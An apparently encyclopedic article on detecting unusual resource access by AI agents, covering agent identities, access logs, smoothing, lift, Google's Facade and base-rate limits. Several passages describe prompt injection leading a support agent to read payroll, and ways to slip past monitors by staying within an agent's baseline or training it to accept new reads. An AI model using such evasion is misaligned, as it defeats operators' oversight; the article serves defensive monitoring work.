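# Anomaly Detection for Resource Access by AI Agents in Multi-Tenant Systems

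## AI agents, tenants, permissions and access logs

Anomaly detection for resource access is a computer-security technique in which a monitor learns from access logs which files, tables and services an account normally uses, then flags access that doesn't fit that pattern. Security teams first used it to watch employees and ordinary software, and they now want it for AI agents. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, with credentials that let it act on other systems. Reviewers also use the logs to find permissions that an agent has but never uses.

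Agents are harder to predict than the software that companies already monitor. A program that uses a conventional service account, such as a backup script, runs fixed code on resources that its developers chose in advance. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent, by contrast, picks its tools while it works, and that the text it reads can change what it does next. An administrator therefore can't learn which tables an agent will open by inspecting its program beforehand, and the nearest substitute is a record of the tables it has already opened.

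### From a message to a log entry

Suppose a software company rents a customer-support platform to several hundred retailers. Each retailer is a tenant, a customer organisation whose data and users share a deployment with those of other customers. The tenants' records sit on the same servers, and access rules keep one retailer's staff out of another's data. Dana, a clerk at a furniture shop that is one of the tenants, asks the platform's AI support agent to find out why order 4471 was charged twice and to draft an apology.

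The model receives Dana's message and a list of tools with a description of each. It cannot open a database itself, so it writes a structured request, such as a call to an invoice-lookup tool with the order number as the argument, and the program that hosts the model carries out the call. The program returns the result to the model, which may then call another tool. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes this pattern as a model calling tools repeatedly in a loop on a person's behalf. Dana's one sentence might lead to a lookup in the orders table, another in the invoices table, and a write to the drafts folder.

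Each call needs a credential, a piece of data that ties the request to an account. That account is a principal, an identity (a person, service or agent) to which an administrator can grant access. A static API key is a secret string that works for whoever holds it, so the invoice service cannot distinguish the real agent from a thief with a copy. A token issued under OAuth, the common standard for letting one program act for a user, can also list what the holder may do, in entries such as "files.read". Surapani and colleagues note that such an entry does not specify the task's purpose or which documents are relevant to it.

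The invoice service must now authenticate and authorise the call. Authentication establishes which principal is calling. Authorisation establishes whether that principal may do what it asks, which the service decides by checking the principal's permissions. A permission is a rule that allows a principal to perform an action on a resource. A resource is anything that a principal can access and that can be named in a log, such as a file, a table, a mailbox or a method of a service. Here the resource is the furniture shop's invoices table, and the agent has permission to read it, so the service allows the call. The model's choice to call the tool has no effect on this decision. In the scheme of Surapani and colleagues, the model proposes an action, and a separate enforcement point outside the model allows or refuses the call.

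How often that check runs matters. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes a scenario involving an agent that sorts support tickets. The organisation adds a scheduling component from an outside supplier and grants it broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component. Because the agent relies on stored authorisation decisions, it can still call sensitive account-management functions that should require a new check each time, and the attacker moves on to the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

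An access log records which principal accessed which resource, and when. Dana's request might leave a line with the time 09:02:14, the principal "support-agent", the action "read", the resource "furniture-shop/invoices" and the outcome "allowed". The system writes this line only if someone has turned on logging at that level. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission*, guidance from Amazon's cloud division, recommends that operators record data events, such as reads of stored content, wherever they need to see more than management calls. Management calls mostly create or reconfigure resources, so a monitor that receives only those would have no record of the agent reading Dana's invoice.

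Several weeks of log lines provide the data for a baseline, a statistical description of a principal's normal access. The monitor compares later accesses with this baseline. If the agent has read orders, invoices and shipping records for sixty days and then opens a fourth table, the monitor detects a first-time access, which is an access to a resource that does not appear in the baseline period.

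### Whose name goes into the log

The principal in that log line was "support-agent". Another operator's log might contain Dana's name, or the name of an account that a dozen programs share. The name depends on how the operator has set up the agent's identity, which is usually done in one of three ways.

| Arrangement | Whose permissions apply | What the log holds after Dana's request |
|---|---|---|
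| The agent has its own identity | The agent's | The agent's name; Dana's only if the platform adds it |
| The agent acts with Dana's delegated authority | Dana's, sometimes with further limits on the agent | Both names, if the token carries both and the service logs them; Dana's alone, if the agent simply logs in as Dana |
| The agent runs on a shared service account | The account's | The account's name, the same for everyone behind it |

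The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that developers build each agent as a distinct principal with its own keys or certificates. A monitor can then keep a separate baseline for each agent, but the agent's identity doesn't show who asked it to act. The Hacker News published an example from Wing Security, a company that sells monitoring for this problem. A marketing firm of about 1,000 employees gives an agent broad access to its customer data so that it can serve several roles. A new employee with deliberately narrow permissions asks the agent to analyse why customers leave, and it returns details about specific customers that he could not have opened himself. In the log, this would look like the agent's normal work of reading customer data. The example names no firm and includes no log, so it is better read as an illustration than as an incident. It shows an old problem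 that security engineers call the confused deputy, in which an intermediary uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

Delegation can close that gap. As AWS describes it, the agent sends the user's login token to an identity service, which verifies it and returns a new token that identifies both the agent and the user. A version for Amazon's Cognito login service puts the agent in one field and the user in another, called "onBehalfOf". If the log records both identities, a monitor can build a baseline for the agent, for Dana, or for the two together.

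Some people delegate more crudely, by giving the agent their password or running it inside their own session. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two identity specialists at the US standards agency, describes this as a common pattern and objects that it lets the agent impersonate the user. The practice also distorts the baseline of the user's normal activity. If the agent opens four hundred files overnight, the log attributes them to the user, and after a few such nights that volume becomes part of the user's baseline.

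Even when every agent has a proper identity, a log may not show which entries came from agents. Microsoft distinguishes agents that act on behalf of a user, agents that operate as autonomous applications, and agents that need a user account of their own. In its audit log, any value other than "notAgentic" in the "agentType" field indicates that an agent was involved. The activity log for Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach data in Microsoft's services, lists agent identities as applications and agents' user accounts as users. Microsoft therefore tells administrators to join it with the sign-in log to find out which entries came from agents.

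The shared service account loses the most information about who made a request. Suppose Dana and a colleague, Omar, each ask the agent something at 09:02, and the log records two reads of the invoices table by "svc-support". The invoice service never received either clerk's name, so no analysis of its log can recover one. An investigator could match the log's times against the platform's chat history, which works well enough at three requests an hour, but at three hundred a minute many chats fit every line. If several agents use the account, the monitor's baseline also combines their behavior. A refunds agent using "svc-support" opens the refunds table every day, so the monitor detects nothing new when the support agent opens that table for the first time. AWS lists a single account for several agents among its anti-patterns because it obscures which agent did what.

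The user's identity can also be lost when one agent hands work to another. Many systems have one agent that plans and others that carry out parts of the plan. The planner may pass on only a summary of Dana's request, and the last agent in the chain may call the invoice service with a credential that identifies only the running program. Surapani and colleagues observe that such an action is authenticated but detached from what the user originally authorised. For agents that exchange messages, AWS suggests passing an identifier along with each message so that an investigator can rebuild the sequence of calls.

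The weaker arrangements are widespread. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reported a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals. Respondents could choose more than one answer; 52% said their agents used an application or workload identity (one that belongs to the running program), 43% a shared or generic service account, 36% a dedicated identity for the agent, and 31% the identity of a human user. Only 32% could distinguish the actions of agents from those of people "very clearly", though some of the other 68% can presumably do it fairly well. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. It is easier to believe that companies often use several arrangements at once, which means that a monitor may have to handle two or three kinds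 of log entry for essentially the same behaviour.

### Permitted, usual and needed

Suppose the furniture shop keeps invoices and payroll in one finance database. The administrator who set up the support agent gave it read access to the whole database because that was quicker than choosing tables. If the agent then reads the payroll table, there are three questions to ask, and their answers can differ: whether the permissions allow the access, whether it is usual for this agent, and whether the task requires it.

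| What the support agent reads | Permitted | Usual | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invoice for the order in the ticket | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One payroll record, because a former employee paid for the order out of their final wages | Yes | No | Yes |
| The payroll table, because a customer's email contained a planted instruction to list salaries | Yes | No | No |
| A customer's full profile on every ticket, where the order number would do | Yes | Yes | No |
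| A supplier's warranty terms, to which nobody granted access | No | No | Yes |

The first question can be answered from the permission settings and the second from the access log, but the third requires knowledge of the task, which usually appears in neither. The two payroll reads might leave near-identical log entries, although one is legitimate and the other results from prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model will read. A monitor that flags first-time access would flag both payroll reads but not the reads of customer profiles, because the agent has been reading those since its first day.

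Need is also the hardest of the three to write down. Least privilege is the principle that a principal should hold only the permissions its task requires, and for a conventional app a developer can list those permissions once. Christodorescu and colleagues give an example of why this fails for agents. A user asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing code, that the work is finished. The agent needs only to open that page and write in its comment box. When the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs permission to write. The permissions it needs change with each request, so nobody could have listed them before the user typed the requests.

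In the NIST draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask industry how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable at deployment. In November 2026, the project's NCCoE web page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the project as soliciting comments.

In practice, organisations fall back on access reviews, in which a reviewer periodically decides whether to keep, narrow or remove each permission a principal holds. The reviewer rarely knows every task the agent will get, so they have to judge need by past use. This is a fair proxy, but it can overstate or understate need. The support agent reads full customer profiles daily, which makes a surplus permission look essential, while a permission needed for the annual tax export goes unused for eleven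 months and looks unnecessary.

Access that fits an agent's usual pattern can also be harmful. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that when attackers operate under a trusted agent's identity, the audit logs appear legitimate and detection comes late. An intruder who used the support agent to copy invoices a few at a time would not access any resource outside the agent's baseline.

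### Alerting and blocking

A detector can work on the log or on the request. One that works on the log reads each entry after the access has happened and raises an alert, which an analyst may see minutes or hours later. This leaves time for slow calculations and for comparing the entry with months of history, and a false alert takes up only some of the analyst's attention. The analyst can revoke the agent's token to prevent the next read, but by then the salaries are already in the model's context and perhaps in a reply to the customer.

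A detector that blocks calls has to sit in their path, beside the permission check, and decide before the data moves. This delays every call, and each wrongly blocked call interrupts someone's work. Suppose the support agent makes 10,000 harmless accesses a day and the detector wrongly flags 1% of them, which is its false positive rate. An alerting system would add 100 items to a queue, while a blocking system could stall up to 100 tickets with no visible reason. If there are also two harmful reads that day and the detector catches both, its precision, the share of flagged events that are harmful, is 2 in 102, or about 2%. An organisation might tolerate that precision in an alerting system but switch off a blocking system within a week.

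A pause falls between the two and holds the call until a person approves it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend monitoring against rules or behavioural baselines that can "trigger alerts or pauses". But people tire of approving, and when agents ask too often, users learn to click "allow" without reading. NIST compares this effect to an attack in which criminals send a victim one login prompt after another until the victim accepts.

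When Baron asked how organisations control high-impact or sensitive actions by agents, 53% reported human approval or review, 39% reported logging and monitoring after the action, and 32% reported checks at run time.

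## The statistics of rare and first-time access

The simplest detector of unusual access counts how often an agent has accessed each resource. Suppose the furniture shop's support agent can reach 50 resources and makes 10,000 accesses in 30 days. It opens the orders table 9,000 times and the refunds table 10 times. The other 990 accesses go to resources such as invoices and shipping records, and none go to payroll. Dividing each count by 10,000 estimates the chance that the next access will go to that resource, which is 90% for orders and 0.1% for refunds.

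For payroll the estimate is zero, which can't be right. A month without a payroll read suggests that such reads are rare, but it doesn't make them impossible. Statisticians handle this with smoothing, which shifts a little probability from the resources an agent has used to the ones it hasn't. The simplest kind, add-one smoothing, adds one imaginary access to every resource. If n is the number of accesses to a resource, N the total number of accesses and V the number of possible resources, the estimate becomes

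p = (n + 1) / (N + V)

The monitor then converts the probability p into surprisal, its negative logarithm. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits, and each extra bit means the access was half as likely.

| Resource | Accesses in 30 days | Estimated probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 9,000 | 9,001 / 10,050, or 90% | 0.2 bits |
| Refunds | 10 | 11 / 10,050, or 0.11% | 9.8 bits |
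| Payroll | 0 | 1 / 10,050, or 0.01% | 13.3 bits |

With the alert threshold at 10 bits, this detector flags a payroll read and ignores a refund.

Add-one smoothing works badly when there are many resources. Suppose an agent has made 10,000 accesses to a store of 50,000 documents and opened 1,000 of them. The formula gives an 82% chance that its next access will be to one of the other 49,000, because it adds one imaginary access per document, and these outnumber the real accesses five to one. A better method is the Good-Turing estimate, which divides the number of documents the agent has opened exactly once by N, the total number of accesses. If there are 300 such documents, the chance of a new document is about 3%. At 333 accesses a day, the agent would make about ten first-time accesses daily during normal work.

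First-time access is common among people too. Sanna Passino, Turcotte and Heard (2020), in *Graph link prediction in computer networks using Poisson matrix factorisation*, studied which users connected to which computers at Los Alamos National Laboratory. They compared 26 days of logins with a baseline from the preceding 56 days. Of 76,240 user-computer pairs, 11,418 (15%) were new. That is about 440 new pairs a day in an organisation with roughly 12,000 user accounts, and they judged that alerting on every new pair would produce far too many alerts to act on.

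First-time access usually has a mundane reason. *First-time Access to an Asset* (Lin, 2017), a post by the chief data scientist of the security company Exabeam, gives the examples of an employee moving to another project and a new database server replacing an old one. Lin still considers first-time access a useful signal because it correlates with malicious behaviour, but not one to use alone.

### Lift

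Surprisal measures how rare an access is for one agent, but some resources are rare for everybody. Suppose refunds make up 0.1% of the accesses by all the shop's agents and payroll makes up 5%, because another agent prepares payslips all day. Lift compares the two rates:

lift = P(a|c) / P(a)

Here a is the access and c is the context, which is whatever the monitor knows about the principal. In the simplest case, c is the agent's name. The support agent's lift for refunds is 0.11% divided by 0.1%, or about 1.1, so it uses refunds about as often as the shop's average agent. Its lift for payroll is 0.01% divided by 5%, or about 0.002, so the support agent is an estimated 500 times less likely to read payroll than the average agent.

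The difference matters most when two reads have the same surprisal. Suppose the support agent has also never opened the table of supplier warranties, which accounts for 0.01% of all access. A first read of warranties and a first read of payroll both score 13.3 bits. But the lift is about 1 for warranties and 0.002 for payroll, so an analyst with time to check only one should choose payroll.

Add-one smoothing can also badly distort lift. Suppose the shop has a table of supplier passwords that accounts for 0.001% of all access. The support agent has never read it, but smoothing puts the agent's probability of reading it at 0.01%. That gives a lift of 10, so the agent appears ten times as likely as average to read the table. The imaginary access added by smoothing will cause the same error for any resource that hardly anyone uses, including some of the most sensitive ones. Lift also ignores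 how much damage an access could do. A monitor may therefore need a separate list of resources where any first read raises an alert.

### Learning lift from mismatched pairs

A classifier can estimate lift without counting each pair separately. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that Google has used on its employees' access since 2018, and proves that, under certain assumptions, its training method ranks events by lift.

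The method starts from real events, each pairing a context with an action. It then creates false events by combining one principal's context with another's action, such as the support agent's context with a payroll read that the payslip agent made. A classifier learns to give low scores to real events and high scores to false ones. Training doesn't require examples of attacks, which is useful because most organisations have very few.

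This produces lift because the pair (a, c) appears among real events with probability P(a,c), but among mismatched events, where the two halves are independent, with probability P(a)P(c). The ratio of the two is P(a,c) / (P(a)P(c)), which equals P(a|c) / P(a). With the figures above, "support agent reads payroll" would appear 500 times as often among the mismatched pairs as among the real ones, so a classifier should be very confident that it is a mismatch.

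The theorem makes this exact under five assumptions:

- The sets of actions and contexts are finite, and the classifier can give each pair its own score, with no features in common between pairs.
- The training procedure draws the two halves of each mismatched pair independently, without checking that they come from different principals.
- The loss, a function ℓ that penalises wrong scores, applies to one pair at a time.
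- The loss is decreasing, differentiable and strictly convex, and its slope approaches zero for large inputs.
- The classifier reaches the lowest possible expected loss.

The classifier's score f(a,c) is then lower than f(a′,c′) exactly when the lift of (a,c) is higher than the lift of (a′,c′).

For the proof, write w for the score of one pair and α for the weight that training gives to mismatched pairs. That pair contributes

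P(a,c) ℓ(−w) + α P(a)P(c) ℓ(w)

to the expected loss. No other pair shares this w, so one can minimise the loss one pair at a time. Setting the derivative to zero and rearranging gives

α ℓ′(w) / ℓ′(−w) = P(a,c) / (P(a)P(c))

The right-hand side is the lift. Because ℓ is decreasing and strictly convex, the left-hand side falls as w rises, so a higher lift always means a lower score. With the common logistic loss, ℓ(t) = ln(1 + e^(−t)), the left-hand side becomes αe^(−w), so w = ln α − ln(lift). With α = 1, refunds score −0.1 and payroll scores 6.2.

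The proof also requires every pair to have some chance of occurring, which matters for first-time access. If P(a,c) is zero, the first term disappears and the loss keeps falling as w grows, so no best score exists. In a finite log, every pair that has not yet occurred has a frequency of zero. A classifier with a separate score for each pair would push the scores of all these pairs towards infinity, and could not tell a harmless first access from a harmful one. Facade avoids this by describing a resource through the people who have used it and an employee through their colleagues, so that evidence about one pair carries over to similar pairs. This makes Facade usable, but it also means that the theorem's assumptions no longer hold.

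Google's training loss compares the scores of a real pair and a mismatched pair instead of scoring one pair at a time. Kantchelian and colleagues cite a result that, for one setting of this loss, training maximises the chance that a mismatched pair scores above a real one. Ranking by lift also maximises that chance. But they tune the setting by experiment, so it's safer to assume that the deployed scores only approximate a ranking by lift.

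A classifier can also succeed at the training task without learning anything about security. In an example from Kantchelian and colleagues, both halves of each pair contain a username, so the model can separate real pairs from mismatched ones almost perfectly by checking whether the names match. It would then give every actual access a score of zero. A similar problem could arise on a multi-tenant platform if a monitor drew its mismatches from several hundred retailers at once, because nearly every false pair would join one retailer's agent to another retailer's table. The classifier could do well by comparing the retailers' names, and would learn little about whether the furniture shop's support agent should have access to the shop's payroll. Drawing the mismatches within each tenant would avoid this.

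### New agents and their peers

An agent that started work this morning has almost no history, which engineers call the cold-start problem. The usual remedy is to borrow from a peer group, a set of principals with similar work. As *Bayesian Models Applied to Cyber Security Anomaly Detection Problems* (2020) puts the reasoning, computer users with similar roles tend to behave alike, so a monitor can compare a new user with their peers. The formula is a small change to add-one smoothing:

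p = (n + kq) / (N + k)

The new term q is the share of the peers' accesses that go to the resource, and k is the weight the monitor gives to the peers. The formula works as if the agent had already made k accesses in the same proportions as its peers. Zhai and Lafferty (2001), in *A Study of Smoothing Methods for Language Models*, tested the same formula in document search, where a short document contains too few words to show how likely the missing ones are. They point out that add-one smoothing is a special case. It sets q to 1/V and k to V, which amounts to assuming that an agent's peers use every resource equally.

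Suppose k is 1,000, and a new support agent that has made 100 accesses opens two resources for the first time. One is a table of delivery complaints, which accounts for 0.1% of accesses by the agent's peers. The other is payroll, which accounts for 0.001%.

| First access to | Peers' share | Surprisal with peer data | Surprisal with add-one smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery complaints | 0.1% | 10.1 bits | 7.2 bits |
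| Payroll | 0.001% | 16.7 bits | 7.2 bits |

Add-one smoothing gives payroll and the other resource the same probability because both have a count of zero. With peer data, the estimated probability of access to payroll is about 100 times lower, so its anomaly score is 6.6 bits higher.

As the agent builds up its own history, its peers' history matters less. The agent's own history has 9% of the weight at 100 accesses, 50% at 1,000 and 91% at 10,000. If the agent reaches 10,000 accesses without opening the complaints table, the surprisal of a first read rises from 10.1 to 13.4 bits. This increase is sensible because a longer history without a read of that table is stronger evidence that the agent does not normally use it.

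Peer data also corrects the estimate of lift. For a resource the agent has never used, n is zero and the lift becomes (k / (N + k)) × q / P(a). The agent's own history affects only the first factor, which is 0.91 for the new agent. The remaining term, q / P(a), compares the agent's peers with everyone else. The password table therefore no longer looks like a speciality of the support agent unless support agents use it more than others do.

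The formula has two practical difficulties. If no peer has ever used a resource, q is zero and the surprisal of a first access is infinite, so the monitor must smooth the peers' share too, for instance towards the share across a larger group. The second difficulty is choosing k. Zhai and Lafferty found that search results depended heavily on the smoothing settings and that the best value varied from one collection of documents to another. An operator would have to test several values of k on later logs and choose the one that best predicts what agents did.

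Peer data helps more in some systems than in others. At Los Alamos, Sanna Passino and colleagues predicted new users' connections first from the average behaviour of all users, then with extra information such as job category and location. They measured how often the model ranked a real connection above a randomly chosen absent one, where guessing would score 50%. The extra information raised this score from 73% to 93% for the computers people logged in from, but only from 97% to 98% for the computers they connected to. Most of those connections went to a few popular servers, which are easy to predict without knowing anything about the user. If a platform's agents all use the same four or five tables, peer groups may add just as little.

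The evidence that peer data reduces false alerts has limits. Lin (2022), in *Sharpening First-Time Access Alerts for Insider Threat Detection*, used a recommender system, the kind of model that suggests films based on what similar viewers watched, to predict which resources employees would soon need. It suppressed almost half of the first-time alerts for three of four types of resource and still caught nearly all the simulated attacks. But Lin simulated those attacks by pairing employees with resources chosen to look out of place, such as ones that neither they nor their peers had used. An attacker who opened only what the victim's peers normally open would be much harder to catch. The method also didn't cover employees with very little history, so their alerts were not suppressed.

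Hawryluk, Hoeltgebaum and colleagues (2022), in *Peer-group Behaviour Analytics of Windows Authentications Events Using Hierarchical Bayesian Modelling*, used a different signal, the number of machines an employee logs into in an hour. They trained their model on 20 days of logs from 7,504 employees of one company and tested it on the next seven days. With everyone in a single group, the model flagged 1.10% of observations. The best version, which accounted for the hour, the weekday, the login method and eight peer groups, flagged 0.57%, which cut the week's alerts from about 4,800 to 2,500. Only part of that drop came from the peer groups, since the hour and weekday alone, with everyone still in one group, lowered the rate to 0.70%. The logs didn't record which events were attacks, so some of the missing alerts could have been useful.

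Hawryluk and colleagues warn that a poor choice of peer group can make detection worse, and their best groups came from login behaviour instead of the company's personnel records. Neither approach applies directly to agents. Kantchelian and colleagues say that Facade's features, such as shared meetings and code reviews, do not apply to AI agents, and that how to describe such principals is an open question. An operator knows which agents share a template, a list of tools and a type of task, and grouping agents by these might work better than grouping people by job title. Such groups would also hide any fault in the template. If every copy of a support agent reads full customer profiles that it doesn't need, the peer data will make that access look normal.

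### Whose history counts

A monitor can build a baseline from one agent's accesses, from all the agents of one tenant, or from similar agents at many tenants. The choice can reverse the ranking of two alerts. The table shows how it affects the assessment of the original support agent's first payroll read, assuming payroll makes up 0.001% of what support agents access across all the retailers.

| Whose accesses form the baseline | Payroll's share | Surprisal of the payroll read |
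|---|---|---|
| The support agent alone, with add-one smoothing | 0.01% | 13.3 bits |
| All the shop's agents | 5% | 4.3 bits |
| Support agents at all retailers | 0.001% | 16.6 bits |

The shop-wide baseline underrates the support agent's payroll read. Because the payslip agent reads payroll all day, the table looks ordinary, and the support agent's read scores well below a refund, at 10 bits. The shop-wide baseline is better at finding access to something that nobody in the shop uses, such as an archive of closed accounts that suddenly gets three hundred reads. A baseline for each agent catches the payroll read, but it takes weeks to build and must be built from scratch for every new agent.

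Comparison across tenants is most useful for a new retailer with no history. It requires common names for resources, so that the monitor can treat one shop's "wages_2026" and another's "payroll" as the same kind of table. It also assumes that tenants work alike. A small family business might use one agent for both customer support and wages, and a baseline drawn from larger retailers would flag that agent every month.

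Pooling across tenants can also distort lift. If P(a) covers the entire platform and each table belongs to one retailer, then for a retailer with 1/300 of the traffic, the lift of all its tables rises 300-fold, and the payroll lift of 0.002 becomes 0.6. Rankings within that retailer stay the same. But the same suspicious read would have a lift of 6 at a retailer ten times smaller, so a queue that ranked all tenants together by lift would put the small ones last.

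Vendors differ in how they separate tenants' data. Proofpoint, a security company, trains a separate model for each tenant and builds each user's profile only from that tenant's data. MMLSpark, an open-source library from Microsoft, includes an access-anomaly model with a tenant column and a "separate tenants" setting that is off by default. Whether an operator may pool its customers' logs depends on isolation and consent as well as statistics.

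A monitor can also combine the levels by using the peer formula twice. It smooths the agent's record towards the combined record of the shop's support agents, and smooths that combined record towards the record of support agents elsewhere. Estimates for a new shop then start from the general pattern and move towards the shop's own pattern as data arrives.

### Old data and new behaviour

The length of the baseline window determines what counts as a first access. Suppose an agent reads a tax table about once a month, at random times. The chance that a window of W days contains none of those reads is e^(−W/30). For a 10-day window, that chance is 72%, so most of the agent's reads of the table would look like first accesses. It falls to about 0.2% for a 180-day window.

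According to Microsoft, its security-monitoring product Sentinel looks back 180 days to decide whether a user has performed an action for the first time or whether the action is uncommon among the user's peers, but only 10 days to decide whether it is uncommon for that user. Microsoft applies such flags to human and non-human identities on AWS. A long window makes sense for an employee who stays in a job for years. But an agent may have had two new models and a dozen new tools in 180 days, in which case much of the baseline describes its behavior before those changes.

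With decay, the monitor halves an access's weight at regular intervals instead of dropping the access on day 181. With a half-life of 30 days, an access from 60 days ago counts as a quarter, and one from 180 days ago as 1/64. The support agent's ten refunds would count as 2.5 after two months without another. For an agent with a steady workload, the weights add up to about 43 days of data. Decay also works well with the peer formula, because n and N both shrink while the agent is idle, and the estimate moves back towards the peers' share.

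Either method has to account for access patterns that change with the calendar. Sanna Passino and colleagues tested a version of their model that treated weekdays, weekends and alternate Fridays separately, since many Los Alamos staff take every other Friday off. This version was somewhat better at predicting new connections but slightly worse overall, perhaps because dividing the data left less for each type of day. Weekends may make little difference for an agent that answers customers around the clock, while the date could be the most important factor for one that reconciles accounts at month-end.

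Some changes happen too abruptly for any window to adapt in time. Suppose the operator gives the support agent a tool for checking warehouse stock, and the agent reads the stock table for the first time on Monday morning. With add-one smoothing, a threshold of 10 bits and counts that update after every access, about nine reads raise alerts before the score falls below the threshold. If the counts update only overnight and the agent makes 200 stock reads that day, all 200 raise alerts.

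Updating the baseline after every access is risky for sensitive tables such as payroll. An intruder reading payroll would also cause about nine alerts, after which the monitor would accept payroll as part of the agent's routine. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) lists among the known problems of anomaly detection that an attacker may teach the system to treat illegitimate activity as ordinary. One precaution is to keep flagged accesses out of the baseline until someone has reviewed them.

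A better approach to planned changes is to report them to the monitor. If the log records the agent's model version and list of tools, the monitor can start a new baseline at each change and use the old baseline in place of the peers, setting q to the agent's share under the previous version. With k at 1,000 and 333 accesses a day, the new behaviour would have as much weight as the old after three days. An operator who adds a tool could also approve in advance the tables that the tool reads.

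A new model may change an agent's behaviour even if the agent's tools stay the same. It might open the shipping record before every invoice, where the old model did so only when a customer asked. A provider's update can reach thousands of agents on the same day, so an agent's peers change too, and the peers' share is briefly as outdated as the agent's own record. The simultaneous change suggests that the cause is harmless. Facade discards high-scoring events when several similar employees do similar things at about the same time, on the assumption that compromising several people is much harder than compromising one. That assumption is weaker for agents, because a planted instruction in one shared document could reach them all.

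Among Google's employees, a year-old Facade model did about as well as a fresh one at the lowest false positive rates. But Facade receives updated descriptions of employees and resources even without retraining. The result is encouraging for detectors that describe principals by their current work, though it provides little evidence about whether an agent's stored counts remain useful after its model changes.

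### Few harmful accesses among millions

Suppose the platform's agents make 2 million accesses a day, of which 5 are harmful, and that a detector catches 3. The share of harmful accesses that it catches, here 60%, is its recall. Its precision depends mostly on the accesses that are harmless:

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

In this formula, r is the recall, f is the false positive rate, and b is the base rate, the share of all accesses that are harmful. Here b is 1 in 400,000.

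| False positive rate | False alerts a day | Harmful accesses caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20,000 | 3 | 0.015% |
| 0.01% | 200 | 3 | 1.5% |
| 0.0003% | 6 | 3 | 33% |
| 0.0003% | 6 | 1 | 14% |

Even at a false positive rate of 0.01%, an analyst would have to review about 68 alerts to find one harmful access. At 0.0003%, one alert in three is real. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging such a detector by its error rate without considering how rare harmful access is.

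The 33% figure is too optimistic because it assumes that recall stays at 60% as the false positive rate falls. Operators lower the false positive rate by raising the score that triggers an alert, which means missing some harmful accesses. The last row of the table therefore assumes that only one is still caught, and even that may be too optimistic. In Google's test of Facade, a false positive rate of roughly 0.0003% was just high enough to detect the highest-scoring of 980 simulated attack accesses. If the platform's recall were as low as 1 in 980, it would catch one harmful access about every 196 days and produce nearly 1,200 false alerts in the meantime. The comparison is somewhat pessimistic, since many of the simulated accesses were innocuous steps such as looking someone up in the staff directory, and one good alert can lead an investigator to the rest of an attack.

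Axelsson made the same argument with a small office network that produced 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffered two intrusions, each of which left ten records. A detector that caught everything, with a false positive rate of 0.001%, would have a precision of 66%. Reducing its recall to 70% would lower precision only to 58%, but raising the false positive rate to 0.1% would lower it to about 2%. A detector can therefore be useful even if it misses quite a lot of attacks, but not if it raises many false alarms. Axelsson expected the problem to grow, because faster computers would produce more records without a matching increase in intrusions. Agents also increase the number of records, since one sentence from a clerk can lead to half a dozen accesses.

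Monitors can improve the base rate by scoring agents instead of individual accesses. If 4,000 agents make 500 accesses each a day and the five harmful ones come from two agents, the base rate rises from 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 2,000. The benefit depends on how the monitor combines the scores. If it flags an agent whenever any one of its accesses crosses the 0.01% threshold, and the false alerts fall at random, it will flag about 195 harmless agents a day, hardly fewer than the 200 false alerts from scoring accesses individually. Adding up surprisal is no better, because the busiest agents would always rank highest. An agent that reads orders 500 times collects about 80 bits from those reads alone, six times the score of a single payroll read. A useful total has to discount repetition and give most weight to accesses that are both unlikely and different from one another.

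## Field tests on employees' access logs

The strongest evidence that a monitor can detect unusual access to individual resources comes from companies' access logs for their own employees, especially Google's. This evidence covers only people. Some parts of the method, such as describing a table by who has used it, could work for any principal, but others depend on people having managers and going to meetings.

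### First-time access as a recommendation

In 2017 Baoming Tang, Qiaona Hu and Derek Lin presented a workshop paper on predicting which resources an employee would soon use. This is the research behind the recommender that, in Lin's account, suppressed about half the first-time alerts for three of four types of resource. It relies on a factorization machine, a model that scores each combination of employee and resource as

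score = w₀ + Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ xᵢxⱼ

Each x represents a fact about the employee or the resource, such as "works in accounts" or "is the ledger server", and equals 1 if the fact is true. Each fact has a weight w and a short vector v. The second sum adds the dot product of the two vectors for each pair of facts. Training makes this product large for facts that often occur together in the log. If accountants often use the ledger server, a new accountant's first login there gets a high score, so the monitor suppresses the alert.

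The log contains no examples of illegitimate access for the model to learn from. Exabeam's *Behavior analytics system for determining the cybersecurity risk*, a patent on the method, describes creating artificial ones, for example by pairing engineers with resources that the HR department used but no engineer did. Lin's simulated attacks were similar pairs, so the detection rate of nearly 100% mostly shows that the model recognises the sort of mismatch it was trained on.

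The suppression figure is more reliable because it comes from real alerts, and Lin had earlier reported reductions of as much as 30% to 50% in real environments. The fourth type of resource was programs that employees run on their computers. For these, the model caught only about 90% of simulated attacks while suppressing half the alerts, perhaps because attackers and ordinary staff run many of the same programs. Agents may pose a similar problem, since many share a few general-purpose tools.

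### How Facade scores an access

Google's Facade also predicts access from the behaviour of colleagues, but its test used real people as attackers. Facade reads logs of document views, database table queries, and requests to internal websites and services. One year of these logs held about 10 trillion actions. Kantchelian and colleagues cut them to about 10 billion by keeping one record per person and resource in each two-hour period and dropping any resource that more than 2,000 people use in a day.

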